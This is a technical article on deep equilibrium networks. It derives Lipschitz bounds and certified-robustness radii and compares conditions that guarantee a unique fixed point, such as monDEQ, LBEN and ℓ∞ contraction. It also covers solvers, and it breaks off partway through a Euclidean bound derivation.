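# Lipschitz bounds and contraction conditions for certified robustness in deep equilibrium networks

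## Equilibrium networks and how a Lipschitz constant certifies a prediction

A deep equilibrium network (DEQ), or equilibrium network, is a neural network that computes its output from the solution of an equation instead of from a stack of layers. For an input vector x, such as the pixels of an image, it finds a vector z of hidden values that satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

and returns y = Cz + Dx. Training adjusts the matrices W, U, C and D and the vector b. The activation function σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A solution z is a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives it back. In a classifier, y holds one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

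Like other neural networks, an equilibrium network can change its prediction when someone alters the input by an amount too small to notice. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A proven upper bound on a network's constant gives, for each input, a distance within which no alteration changes the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have looked for conditions on W that make it possible to prove such bounds for equilibrium networks, and for ways to train networks that satisfy those conditions.

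### From layers to a fixed point

An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A weight-tied network uses the same weights in every layer. In the version relevant here, each layer also receives the original input x, so layer k + 1 computes zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wzₖ + Ux + b). If the hidden values converge as the depth grows, their limit z satisfies z = σ(Wz + Ux + b). An equilibrium network looks for this z directly, which makes it a weight-tied network of unlimited depth.

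The idea has forerunners in work on recurrent networks from the late 1980s, but its current form dates from 2019, when two groups published it at about the same time. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) applied it to language modelling in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. On a corpus of Wikipedia articles, their equilibrium version of an 18-layer transformer reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 23.2, against 23.6 for the original, and used 3.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 9.0, but it took 2.8 times as long to train. In *Implicit Deep Learning*, El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019) studied when the plain equation given above has a solution and how far the solution moves under perturbation. By 2021 the approach had scaled to ImageNet classification and image segmentation, according to *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021). *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks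 Effective Depth* (2026) still builds on it.

The large language models among these replace σ(Wz + Ux + b) in the equation with a whole transformer block. Most of the Lipschitz theory concerns the simpler form, which *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) writes in nearly the same notation. This restriction matters because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as noted in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026).

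Feedforward networks are a special case of the equation. Take a single input x and two hidden layers of one ReLU unit each, with z₁ = σ(2x), z₂ = σ(3z₁) and y = z₂. Stack the hidden values into one vector z = (z₁, z₂). The same network now has U = (2, 0) and

W = the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0).

Every entry of W on or above the diagonal is zero, so W is strictly lower-triangular and each unit depends only on earlier ones. For x = 1, iterating from z = (0, 0) gives (2, 0), then (2, 6), then (2, 6) again, so the iteration converges in two steps, one for each layer. Bai and colleagues prove that any feedforward network can be written in a form like this, with a hidden vector as long as all its layers combined. El Ghaoui and colleagues list the layers in the opposite order, which makes W strictly upper-triangular, and point out that solving the equation by back substitution is then the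 usual forward pass.

A general W also allows feedback. Suppose the second unit also feeds into the first, with weight a, so that the top row of W becomes (0, a). For positive x, the equations give z₁ = 2x + 3a·z₁, so z₁ = 2x/(1 − 3a) if 3a is below 1. With a = 0.3, the output for x = 1 is 60 instead of 6, and every change in x has ten times its former effect, although the new weight is much smaller than the two old ones. With a = 0.4, the equation has no solution for x = 1 and two solutions for x = −1. A network is well-posed if the equation has exactly one solution for every input, and a guarantee about the output requires this property.

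Repeating the layer can find z, but Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, an approximate form of Newton's method, to solve σ(Wz + Ux + b) − z = 0, stopping once the left side was within a tolerance of zero. The computed output therefore has a small numerical error, and a theorem about the exact fixed point applies to it only up to that error.

For training, the network needs the derivative of z with respect to each weight θ. Write f for σ(Wz + Ux + b), and J for the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to z at the solution. Differentiating both sides of z = f gives dz/dθ = J·dz/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and so

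(I − J)·dz/dθ = ∂f/∂θ.

This is implicit differentiation. It requires solving only one linear system, however the solver reached z, and it saves memory because the computer need not store any intermediate states. Replacing θ with the input x gives the sensitivity of the hidden state to the input, which has the inverse of I − J as a factor. In the two-unit example, that inverse contributes the factor 1/(1 − 3a).

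### Surviving attacks and being certified

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is chosen to alter the prediction and is usually too small for a person to notice. Two groups independently found such perturbations for trained classifiers in 2013 and 2014, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits.

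Calling a perturbation "small" requires a norm, which measures a vector's size. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry. The two can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 has ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 1 has size 1 in both norms, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ but the smaller in ℓ2. A guarantee holds for the norm in which it was proved, and Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* that a network with a small ℓ2 Lipschitz constant can still be very sensitive to tiny changes spread over the whole input.

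One way to assess a classifier's robustness is to attack it by searching for a perturbation that changes the prediction, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists. Defences judged this way have a poor record. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that a better attack defeated defensive distillation, once among the most prominent defences, and that other researchers found many of the defences in ICLR 2018 papers inadequate soon after the papers were accepted. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs, has held up better, but it also relies on a search that only approximates the worst case, and Brau and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee.

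A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the prediction provably stays the same. A network may resist every small perturbation even though nobody can prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives an input's exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right, since a classifier can be wrong about an image and provably give the same wrong answer for everything near it. The usual metric, certified accuracy at ε, therefore counts only the test inputs for which the prediction is correct and the certified radius is at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A wide gap between these two bounds may come from a weak proof, a weak attack or both.

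Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it can become infeasible as networks get larger. Certifying with a Lipschitz constant is faster but inexact. Once the constant is known, certifying a new input takes one evaluation of the network and a division.

### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the scores y(x) have Lipschitz constant L when the ℓ∞ norm measures both inputs and scores. By definition, for any perturbation δ,

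‖y(x + δ) − y(x)‖∞ ≤ L‖δ‖∞.

No single score can then move by more than L‖δ‖∞. Let m be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. In the worst case the winning score falls by L‖δ‖∞ while a rival rises by the same amount, and the lead shrinks by 2L‖δ‖∞. Some lead remains as long as this is less than m. The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation with

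‖δ‖∞ < m/(2L).

In the ℓ2 norm the argument is the same but the factor changes, because L now limits the length of the whole change in the scores. If the winning score falls by t and one rival rises by t, the change has length √2·t and the lead shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times that length. The lead over class j is the inner product of the scores with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other change of equal length shrinks the lead more. The radius is therefore m/(√2·L), as Tsuzuku and colleagues showed. Luo and colleagues prove a version for every ℓp norm, with the factor 2^(1−1/p), which equals √2 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows.

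Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5. If its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 5, the certified radius is 1.5/(2 × 5) = 0.15. A perturbation of that size can change each score by at most 0.75, which is just enough to tie the top two scores at 3.25. The third class would need a perturbation of at least 0.35 to tie with the first, so it does not affect the certified radius. If the same network's ℓ2 constant is 3, its ℓ2 radius is 1.5/(√2 × 3), or about 0.35. The two radii measure perturbations in different norms, so the larger ℓ2 value does not by itself mean a stronger guarantee.

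The proof needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, but a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a convolutional network trained in the usual way. They compared their computed bound with the steepest slopes they could find anywhere, then with the slopes near each image, and then with the perturbations that the DeepFool attack needed. The computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope found, and the other two steps contributed factors of only 1.13 and 1.82. Altogether, the certified radius was about 80 times smaller than a perturbation that changed the prediction, and nearly all of the gap came from the bound on L. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so the true constant may be higher and the bound somewhat less loose than this suggests.

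### Why a small constant proves nothing by itself

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a lower L does not by itself mean a more robust network. Dividing C and D by ten, with W, U and b unchanged, divides every score by ten without moving the fixed point. The scores in the example become 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, and the ℓ∞ constant drops from 5 to 0.5. The first class still wins, now with a margin of 0.15, and the radius is 0.15/(2 × 0.5) = 0.15, the same as before. The margin and L shrink by the same factor for every input and in every norm, so this rescaling leaves every certified radius unchanged.

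A network that returns the same scores for every input has L = 0, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method produces such constant functions if the user demands too large a radius. A large margin is also not enough without a limit on L. Brau and colleagues found that a conventional network's margin of 10.2 on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L held at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 in the same kind of plot.

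Rescaling does change a classifier's probabilities. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first class about 80% in the original example and about 39% after the scores are divided by ten. Training usually minimises a loss computed from these probabilities, so the scale of the scores affects what the network learns. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that tuning the loss's temperature, a multiplier on the scores, is equivalent to tuning L. *LiST* (2026) makes the same connection for temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy.

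This makes experiments harder to interpret. *LiST* reports, for instance, that a network with L fixed at 1 was much less accurate than one with L fixed at 32. If the first network's scores were multiplied by 32 inside the loss, the two training problems would be the same. Some of the accuracy gap between a tight and a loose limit may therefore come from the scale of the loss rather than from a real trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Comparing certified accuracy at a stated ε avoids part of this problem, since rescaling a trained network does not change its certified accuracy.

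Using the certificate for equilibrium networks raises two questions. The first is how to obtain an L that is both valid and tight. The certificate divides by L, so an underestimate produces a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one published certifier that let it declare a model robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though attacks succeeded within the certified distance. A tight L is harder to obtain than for ordinary networks, because the usual quick bound multiplies the constants of the layers and an equilibrium network has no last layer at which to stop. Adding up the effect of x on every layer gives the series ‖U‖(1 + ‖W‖ + ‖W‖² + …), where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The sum is finite only if ‖W‖ is below 1. The two-layer feedforward example has ‖W‖ = 3, so this bound is infinite, although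 the network's true constant is 6.

Enforcing the limit can make training much slower. Revay and colleagues cite an earlier method that imposed a tight bound on feedforward networks during training and took almost 50 times as long as ordinary training. Enforcing the limit can also reduce accuracy, because every condition on W rules out some networks, possibly including those that fit the data best.

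## Conditions that guarantee exactly one fixed point

For a given input, Ux + b is a constant vector c, so the equation to solve is z = σ(Wz + c). With a single ReLU unit, W is a number w and the equation becomes z = max(0, wz + c). Suppose w = 2. If c = 1, there is no solution, because z = 0 would require 0 = 1 and a positive z would have to satisfy z = 2z + 1, whose only solution is −1. If c = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions. If w is below 1, there is exactly one solution for every c, namely 0 when c ≤ 0 and c/(1 − w) when c > 0. El Ghaoui and colleagues use this example to show why the weights need a condition.

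Only positive feedback can prevent a unique fixed point here. A weight of −100 still gives exactly one, because the right-hand side falls as z rises. The conditions below all guarantee well-posedness for every slope-restricted activation, such as ReLU or tanh, whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. They are sufficient but not necessary, and they differ mainly in how many well-posed weight matrices they exclude.

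### Limits on the size of W

The simplest condition is ‖W‖ < 1, in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. Since the slope of σ never exceeds 1, σ never moves two values further apart. Two states at distance d are therefore at most ‖W‖d apart after one pass through the layer. This makes the layer a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. Repeating the layer shrinks the gap between successive states geometrically, so the states converge to a fixed point. There cannot be a second one, because the layer would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both in place.

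For one unit, this condition requires w to lie between −1 and 1, although every w below 1 gives exactly one fixed point. It also excludes the two-layer feedforward network from the previous section, whose W has rows (0, 0) and (3, 0) and so has norm 3.

El Ghaoui and colleagues get a better condition by tracking each entry separately, using the matrix |W| of absolute values of the entries of W. Each pass multiplies the vector of absolute changes in the hidden units by at most |W|, so k passes multiply it by at most |W|ᵏ. The condition is that the largest eigenvalue of |W|, called its Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue, is below 1, which makes these powers tend to zero. In any feedforward network, |W| is strictly triangular and all its eigenvalues are zero, so the condition holds however large the weights are. Adding the feedback weight a to the two-layer example raises the eigenvalue to √(3a), which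 reaches 1 at a = 1/3, exactly where the equation stops being well-posed.

Rescaling the hidden units can bring ‖W‖∞ arbitrarily close to the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of |W|, but not below it. Requiring this eigenvalue to be below 1 therefore still limits the size of W, measured with the best scale for each unit. Because |W| discards the signs of the entries, the condition can reject a W that is well-posed. For example, a triangular W is well-posed with ReLU if and only if every diagonal entry is below 1, but a single diagonal entry below −1 pushes the eigenvalue above 1.

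### Keeping the sign of the feedback

The matrix measure keeps this sign. It is the rate at which the norm of I + hW grows as h leaves zero:

μ(W) = lim (‖I + hW‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

The matrix measure of a single number w is w, whereas its norm is |w|. In the ℓ2 norm, μ2(W) is the largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2. In the ℓ∞ norm, μ∞(W) is the largest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. A matrix measure can be negative and never exceeds the corresponding norm. For a nonlinear map, the largest matrix measure of its Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) is the one-sided Lipschitz constant. Jafarpour and colleagues give the example f(s) = −s − s³, which has a one-sided Lipschitz constant of −1 but no finite Lipschitz constant.

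The matrix W with rows (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1) has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.12, an ℓ∞ norm of 1.5 and a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of 1.5, so it fails every condition given so far. Its measures, μ2 = −1 and μ∞ = −0.5, are both far below 1.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, introduced the monDEQ, an equilibrium network whose weights always satisfy μ2(W) < 1. To see why this rules out a second solution, let Δ be the difference between two solutions for the same input. The input to unit i then differs by (WΔ)ᵢ and its output by Δᵢ. Because the slope lies between 0 and 1, the output difference has the same sign as the input difference, or is zero, and is no larger. Hence

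Δᵢ(WΔ)ᵢ ≥ Δᵢ².

Summing over all units gives ΔᵀWΔ ≥ ‖Δ‖². But μ2(W) < 1 means ΔᵀWΔ < ‖Δ‖² for every nonzero Δ, so Δ must be zero.

The argument still works if one multiplies each unit's inequality by its own positive number λᵢ before adding. With Λ as the diagonal matrix of these numbers, uniqueness then follows from the diagonal condition: for some positive diagonal Λ, the matrix

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

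is positive definite. Revay and colleagues made this the basis of their Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN). The monDEQ condition is the special case Λ = I.

A matrix W with rows (0, p) and (0, q) illustrates the gain. The monDEQ condition requires q < 1 and p² < 4(1 − q). With Λ = diag(1, t), the second requirement becomes p² < 4t(1 − q), which a large enough t satisfies for any p. Only q < 1 remains, and with ReLU that is also necessary. Similarly, the two-layer feedforward example, which has μ2 = 1.5, fails the monDEQ condition but satisfies the diagonal condition with Λ = diag(3, 1).

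For ReLU networks, however, the larger set of matrices adds no new functions. Multiplying each hidden unit by a positive number and adjusting W, U, b and C to match leaves the output unchanged. Using √λᵢ as the scale factors turns any W that satisfies the diagonal condition into one with μ2 below 1. A monDEQ can therefore represent any function that an LBEN without a prescribed Lipschitz bound can, although training may lead the two to different solutions. This equivalence does not extend to tanh, because rescaling its input does not rescale its output by the same factor.

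Existence needs a separate argument. Every slope-restricted activation is a proximal operator, which means that σ(s) is the value of t that minimises ½(s − t)² + f(t) for some convex function f. For ReLU, f is zero for t ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise. Winston and Kolter use this fact to replace the layer with a damped version that has the same fixed points:

z ← σ_α((1 − α)z + α(Wz + c)).

Here α is a positive step size and σ_α is the proximal operator of αf, which is also ReLU when σ is ReLU. Let m = 1 − μ2(W) and L = ‖I − W‖2. The linear part of the step multiplies squared distances by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², and σ_α does not increase them. For α below 2m/L², the step is therefore a contraction, and Banach's theorem gives exactly one fixed point. Measuring distances with the weights Λ extends the proof to the diagonal condition. Λ has to be diagonal because σ acts on each unit separately.

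The diagonal condition is not necessary. A counterexample is a ring of three ReLU units, each receiving input from the next with weight −3. Substituting around the ring gives z₁ as a continuous, non-increasing function of itself, so there is exactly one solution for every c. The diagonal condition would require λ₂ > (9/4)λ₁, λ₃ > (9/4)λ₂ and λ₁ > (9/4)λ₃, which is impossible for positive λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃.

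### The ℓ∞ version

Jafarpour and colleagues start from the ℓ∞ norm instead. Their non-Euclidean monotone operator network (NEMON) requires positive weights ηᵢ such that, for every row i,

Wᵢᵢ + Σ |Wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The largest of these row values is the weighted μ∞(W). Uniqueness again follows from comparing two solutions, this time at the unit i where |Δᵢ|/ηᵢ is largest. Under the condition, that unit's input changes by less than |Δᵢ| in the direction of Δᵢ. Its output would then have to change by more than its input in that direction, which a slope of at most 1 does not allow.

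The matrix with rows (−10, 10.9) and (0, 0.9) satisfies the ℓ∞ condition but fails the monDEQ condition, because μ∞ = 0.9 and μ2 ≈ 3.16. The rotation-like matrix with rows (0, k) and (−k, 0) satisfies the monDEQ condition for every k but fails the ℓ∞ condition when k ≥ 1. Its symmetric part is zero, so μ2 = 0, while its weighted μ∞ is at least k for any choice of weights.

Both matrices satisfy the diagonal condition, which the weighted μ∞ condition always implies. To see why, let M be the matrix with 1 − Wᵢᵢ on the diagonal and −|Wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. The μ∞ condition means that every entry of Mη is positive. Since η is positive and M has no positive off-diagonal entries, M and Mᵀ have inverses without negative entries. There is therefore a positive vector ξ for which every entry of Mᵀξ is positive. Set λᵢ = ξᵢ/ηᵢ. Since Λη = ξ, the symmetric matrix ΛM + MᵀΛ sends η to ΛMη + Mᵀξ, which is positive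 in every entry. After weighting by η, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is positive definite. The matrix 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ has the same diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are no larger in absolute value, so it is positive definite too. For the matrix with rows (−10, 10.9) and (0, 0.9), the diagonal condition holds with Λ = diag(1, 30).

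### Contracting flows

Another way to prove that a fixed point exists is to treat it as the resting point of a flow, ż = −z + σ(Wz + c), where ż is the rate of change of z over time. If the flow contracts, meaning that it brings any two states together at a guaranteed rate in some fixed norm, it has exactly one resting point. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, looked for the widest condition of this kind that a computer can check efficiently. They measure distance with a weighted Euclidean norm, ‖Δ‖² = ΔᵀPΔ, where P is positive definite but need not be diagonal. Their S-contraction condition requires such a P, a positive diagonal Q and a rate r > 0 for which the block matrix with rows

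(−2(1 − r)P, P + WᵀQ) and (P + QW, −2Q)

has no positive eigenvalue.

To see where it comes from, let Δ be the gap between two states and s the resulting gap between the outputs of σ. The squared distance changes at the rate 2ΔᵀP(s − Δ). The limits on the slope guarantee that sᵀQ(WΔ − s) is never negative. The block condition states that

2ΔᵀP(s − Δ) + 2sᵀQ(WΔ − s) ≤ −2r·ΔᵀPΔ

for all Δ and s. Since the second term on the left is at least zero, the squared distance shrinks at least at rate 2r. Checking contraction exactly would take one inequality for each of the 2ⁿ on–off patterns of n units, whereas this condition is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

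Setting s = Δ in the inequality gives the diagonal condition with Λ = Q, so S-contraction implies it. Gokhale and colleagues show that the converse fails, using the rotation-like matrix with k = 4. The slopes of the activation act as a diagonal matrix D in front of W, and switching one unit off can stop the entries k and −k from cancelling. With only the first unit active, DW has rows (0, k) and (0, 0), and its μ2 is k/2 instead of 0. The Euclidean norm therefore fails once k reaches 2. No other P helps, because a quarter turn swaps the two single-unit patterns without changing W. If some P worked, its rotated copy and the average of the two would also work, but that average is a multiple of the identity, which gives the Euclidean norm again.

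The same reasoning applies to the matrix with rows (−8, 7) and (−7, −8). It has μ∞ = −1, so its flow contracts in the ℓ∞ norm. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) covers this setting in detail. But the flow does not contract in any weighted Euclidean norm, so the μ∞ condition does not imply S-contraction. The table compares the conditions on six matrices. Values in the first four numerical columns must be below 1 for the corresponding condition to hold, and the μ∞ column gives the infimum over all choices of weights.

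| Rows of W | ‖W‖2 | Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue | μ2 | Weighted μ∞ | S-contraction | Diagonal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| (−1, 0.5), (−0.5, −1) | 1.12 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | yes | yes |
| (−10, 10.9), (0, 0.9) | 14.8 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| (0, 1.5), (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| (0, 4), (−4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | no | yes |
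| (−8, 7), (−7, −8) | 10.6 | 15 | −8 | −1 | no | yes |

Every condition in the table implies the diagonal condition. The Perron–Frobenius condition also implies the weighted μ∞ condition, and ‖W‖2 < 1 implies both μ2 < 1 and S-contraction. Of μ2 < 1, weighted μ∞ < 1 and S-contraction, none implies either of the others. If W is symmetric, μ2 < 1, S-contraction and the diagonal condition are equivalent, which follows from a result by Gokhale and colleagues.

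### Two existence proofs that do not cover every case

The October 2020 preprint by Revay and colleagues offers two existence proofs for the diagonal condition, but both are valid only if W has a symmetry that the condition does not require. One proof takes the fixed point to be the minimiser of a strongly convex function whose quadratic term is ½zᵀΛ(I − W)z. The gradient of this term depends only on the symmetric part of Λ(I − W), so the minimiser solves the fixed-point equation only if Λ(I − W) is symmetric. For the rotation-like matrix with k = 4, c = (1, 1) and ReLU, the fixed point is (1, 0), but the minimiser with Λ = I is (1, 1) because the function does not depend on W.

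Their other proof is meant to show that the closely related flow v̇ = −v + Wσ(v) + c contracts in a fixed weighted Euclidean norm. One step keeps only the real part of a complex expression, but the omitted imaginary part vanishes only if ΛW is symmetric. The rotation-like matrix with k = 30 is a counterexample. Suppose only the first unit is active for 0.1 time units, then only the second for another 0.1. Apart from a decay factor of e^(−0.1) in each phase, the first phase multiplies the gap between two nearby states by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1), and the second by the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Over the full cycle, with decay included, some gaps grow by a factor of about 5.6. Contraction in a fixed norm would require each phase to shrink every gap in that norm, so no such norm exists.

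The theorem still holds without symmetry, because the monotone-operator argument with the damped step proves existence and uniqueness without assuming it. The flow also still converges to the fixed point, which Forti and Tesi proved in 1995 for flows of this type under the diagonal condition, as *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) recounts. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the flow stops. Two paths can therefore move apart for a while even though both end at the same point.

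### Computing the fixed point

A solver can fail to find a fixed point even when exactly one exists. For one ReLU unit with w = −3 and c = 1, the only solution is z = 0.25, but repeating the layer from z = 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Plain iteration is proven to converge under the norm and Perron–Frobenius conditions, but the other conditions need a different solver. Broyden's method, the solver used in the original equilibrium networks, can also fail. When Winston and Kolter used it to train small convolutional networks, training diverged within a few epochs, even when the weights satisfied the monDEQ condition and the solver was allowed 300 iterations.

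Averaged iteration moves only part of the way at each step:

z ← (1 − α)z + ασ(Wz + c).

The iteration z ← (1 − α)z + ασ(Wz + c) follows the flow ż = −z + σ(Wz + c) in steps of length α. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, in any norm, it converges for small enough α if the layer's one-sided Lipschitz constant ℓ is below 1. The guaranteed speed depends on κ = (1 + L)/(1 − ℓ), where L is the layer's Lipschitz constant. With the best step size, each step multiplies the error by at most about 1 − 1/(4κ²).

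In a weighted ℓ∞ norm, they can guarantee much faster convergence. Let d be the size of the most negative diagonal entry of W, or zero if there is none, and let μ₊ be the weighted μ∞(W), or zero if that is negative. The best step size is α = 1/(1 + d), and each step multiplies the error by at most

1 − (1 − μ₊)/(1 + d).

The guaranteed factor equals 1 − 1/κ∞, where κ∞ = (1 + d)/(1 − μ₊) is never larger than κ. If κ∞ and κ are both 10, cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 steps under the ℓ∞ guarantee and about 2,900 under the general one. For the single unit with w = −3, the step size is 1/4 and the guaranteed factor is 3/4, although the first step from z = 0 lands exactly on the fixed point, 0.25. Convergence can still be slow when the matrix is close to the limit. With rows (−10, 10.9) and (0, 0.9), the guaranteed factor is 0.991, which corresponds to about 760 steps for the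 same thousandfold reduction.

This guarantee depends on the ℓ∞ norm because multiplying the rows of W by slopes between 0 and 1 cannot raise μ∞ above μ₊. It can raise μ2, as it did for the rotation-like matrix, so a monDEQ places the averaging inside the activation, as in the damped step of the existence proof. This method is called forward–backward splitting, and its drawback is that α must stay below 2m/L². For the rotation-like matrix with k = 30, m is 1 and L² is 901, so the limit is about 0.0022. Even with the best α, reducing the error bound a thousandfold takes about 12,400 steps.

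Peaceman–Rachford splitting avoids this limit by solving the linear part of the equation exactly. It keeps an auxiliary vector u alongside z and repeats four operations:

1. Reflect u through z to get p = 2z − u.
2. Solve (I + α(I − W))q = p + αc for q.
3. Reflect again to get the new u = 2q − p.
4. Set z = σ_α(u).

It converges for every α > 0 when μ2(W) < 1. On the same matrix with k = 30, the best α cuts the error bound a thousandfold in about 210 steps instead of 12,400. However, it requires a linear solve, which in a fully connected network means inverting an n × n matrix. The inversion takes time proportional to n³, but the inverse can be reused for every iteration and every image in a batch until W changes. For convolutions, Winston and Kolter compute the inverse with fast Fourier transforms, which makes each iteration two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution.

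On a large monDEQ trained on CIFAR-10, forward–backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125, while Peaceman–Rachford with a well-chosen α was much faster. The number of Peaceman–Rachford iterations rose during training as L increased. The condition on μ2 does not limit L, so a network can remain well-posed while its fixed point takes more iterations to compute.

Jafarpour and colleagues report the average number of iterations in a forward pass. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, NEMON took 12 averaged iterations, monDEQ took 17 Peaceman–Rachford iterations, and a network trained with ‖W‖∞ ≤ 0.95 took 10 plain iterations. A training epoch took 9.8, 9.5 and 5.8 seconds respectively. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, monDEQ took 5 iterations and NEMON took 10, but an epoch took 101.8 seconds for monDEQ and 75.0 for NEMON. Each system had its own trained weights,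 so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the solver. Still, they show that iteration counts are a poor guide to running time when one method inverts a matrix and the other only multiplies by it.

Revay and colleagues also list FISTA, an accelerated method for convex minimisation. They used it for their convolutional networks because it needs no inverse. Its convergence proof assumes a minimisation problem, so the theorem covers the equilibrium equation only when ΛW is symmetric.

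The choice of solver thus affects which condition is worth imposing. Gokhale and colleagues acknowledge that Peaceman–Rachford works for a larger set of matrices than S-contraction, but consider it impractical for large graph networks because it requires a matrix inverse. If a graph has N nodes with h hidden values each, computing the inverse takes time proportional to h³N³ and memory proportional to h²N², and destroys the graph's sparsity. The flow only multiplies by W and the graph's connections, so each node can compute its part from its neighbours' values.

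## Deriving the Lipschitz bound of a fixed point

The conditions that guarantee a single fixed point also limit how far it moves when the input changes. For example, if a single ReLU unit satisfies z = max(0, wz + ux) with w < 1, the solution for positive ux is z = ux/(1 − w), so a change in x changes z by u/(1 − w) times as much. Here u is the direct effect of the input on the unit, and 1 − w is the distance between the feedback weight and 1, the value at which the equation stops being well-posed. The bounds for whole networks have the same form.

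### The perturbed fixed-point theorem

Write F(z, x) for the layer σ(Wz + Ux + b). Let ℓ be its one-sided Lipschitz constant in z, and let Lₓ be its ordinary Lipschitz constant in x for fixed z, which is at most ‖U‖. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that if ℓ is below 1, the solutions z and z′ for two inputs x and x′ satisfy

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ Lₓ‖x′ − x‖/(1 − ℓ).

The theorem holds in any norm if the layer is differentiable in z. It also extends to ReLU for weighted ℓ∞ norms, where ℓ is the weighted μ∞(W), or zero if that is negative.

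The proof uses the inequality ‖(I − A)v‖ ≥ (1 − μ(A))‖v‖, which holds for every vector v. By the definition of the matrix measure, (I + hA)v has norm at most (1 + hμ(A))‖v‖ for small h > 0, up to terms that vanish faster than h. The same vector equals (1 + h)v − h(I − A)v, so its norm is at least (1 + h)‖v‖ − h‖(I − A)v‖. Combining the two bounds, dividing by h and letting h → 0 gives the inequality.

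Now let Δ = z′ − z and split it into two parts:

Δ = [F(z′, x′) − F(z, x′)] + [F(z, x′) − F(z, x)].

The first bracket equals AΔ, where A is the average of the layer's Jacobian along the segment from z to z′. Averaging cannot raise the matrix measure above its largest value on the segment, so μ(A) ≤ ℓ. The second bracket therefore equals (I − A)Δ and has norm at least (1 − ℓ)‖Δ‖. Its norm is also at most Lₓ‖x′ − x‖, so the theorem follows.

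Lim's lemma (1985) covers more general maps but uses the layer's ordinary Lipschitz constant instead of ℓ. For one ReLU unit with w = −100, that constant is 100, so the lemma gives no bound. The one-sided constant is 0, because −100 times the slope of σ is never positive, so the theorem gives a bound of |u|. The true constant is |u|/101, so this bound is still far from tight.

This bound does not grow with the number of passes through the layer, unlike the quick bound for ordinary deep networks. With w = 0.5, the effect of the input after k passes is |u|(1 + 0.5 + … + 0.5ᵏ⁻¹), which never exceeds 2|u|, the theorem's bound.

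### A Euclidean bound for monDEQ

In the ℓ2 norm, the theorem does not always apply to a monDEQ. For the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), switching one unit off raises μ2 to 2, so ℓ = 2 and the theorem gives no bound. The slope restriction on σ gives a bound directly.

Let δ = x′ − x be the change in the input. The input to unit i changes by (WΔ + Uδ)ᵢ and its output by Δᵢ, so the slope inequality used in the uniqueness proof becomes

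Δᵢ(WΔ + Uδ)ᵢ ≥ Δᵢ².

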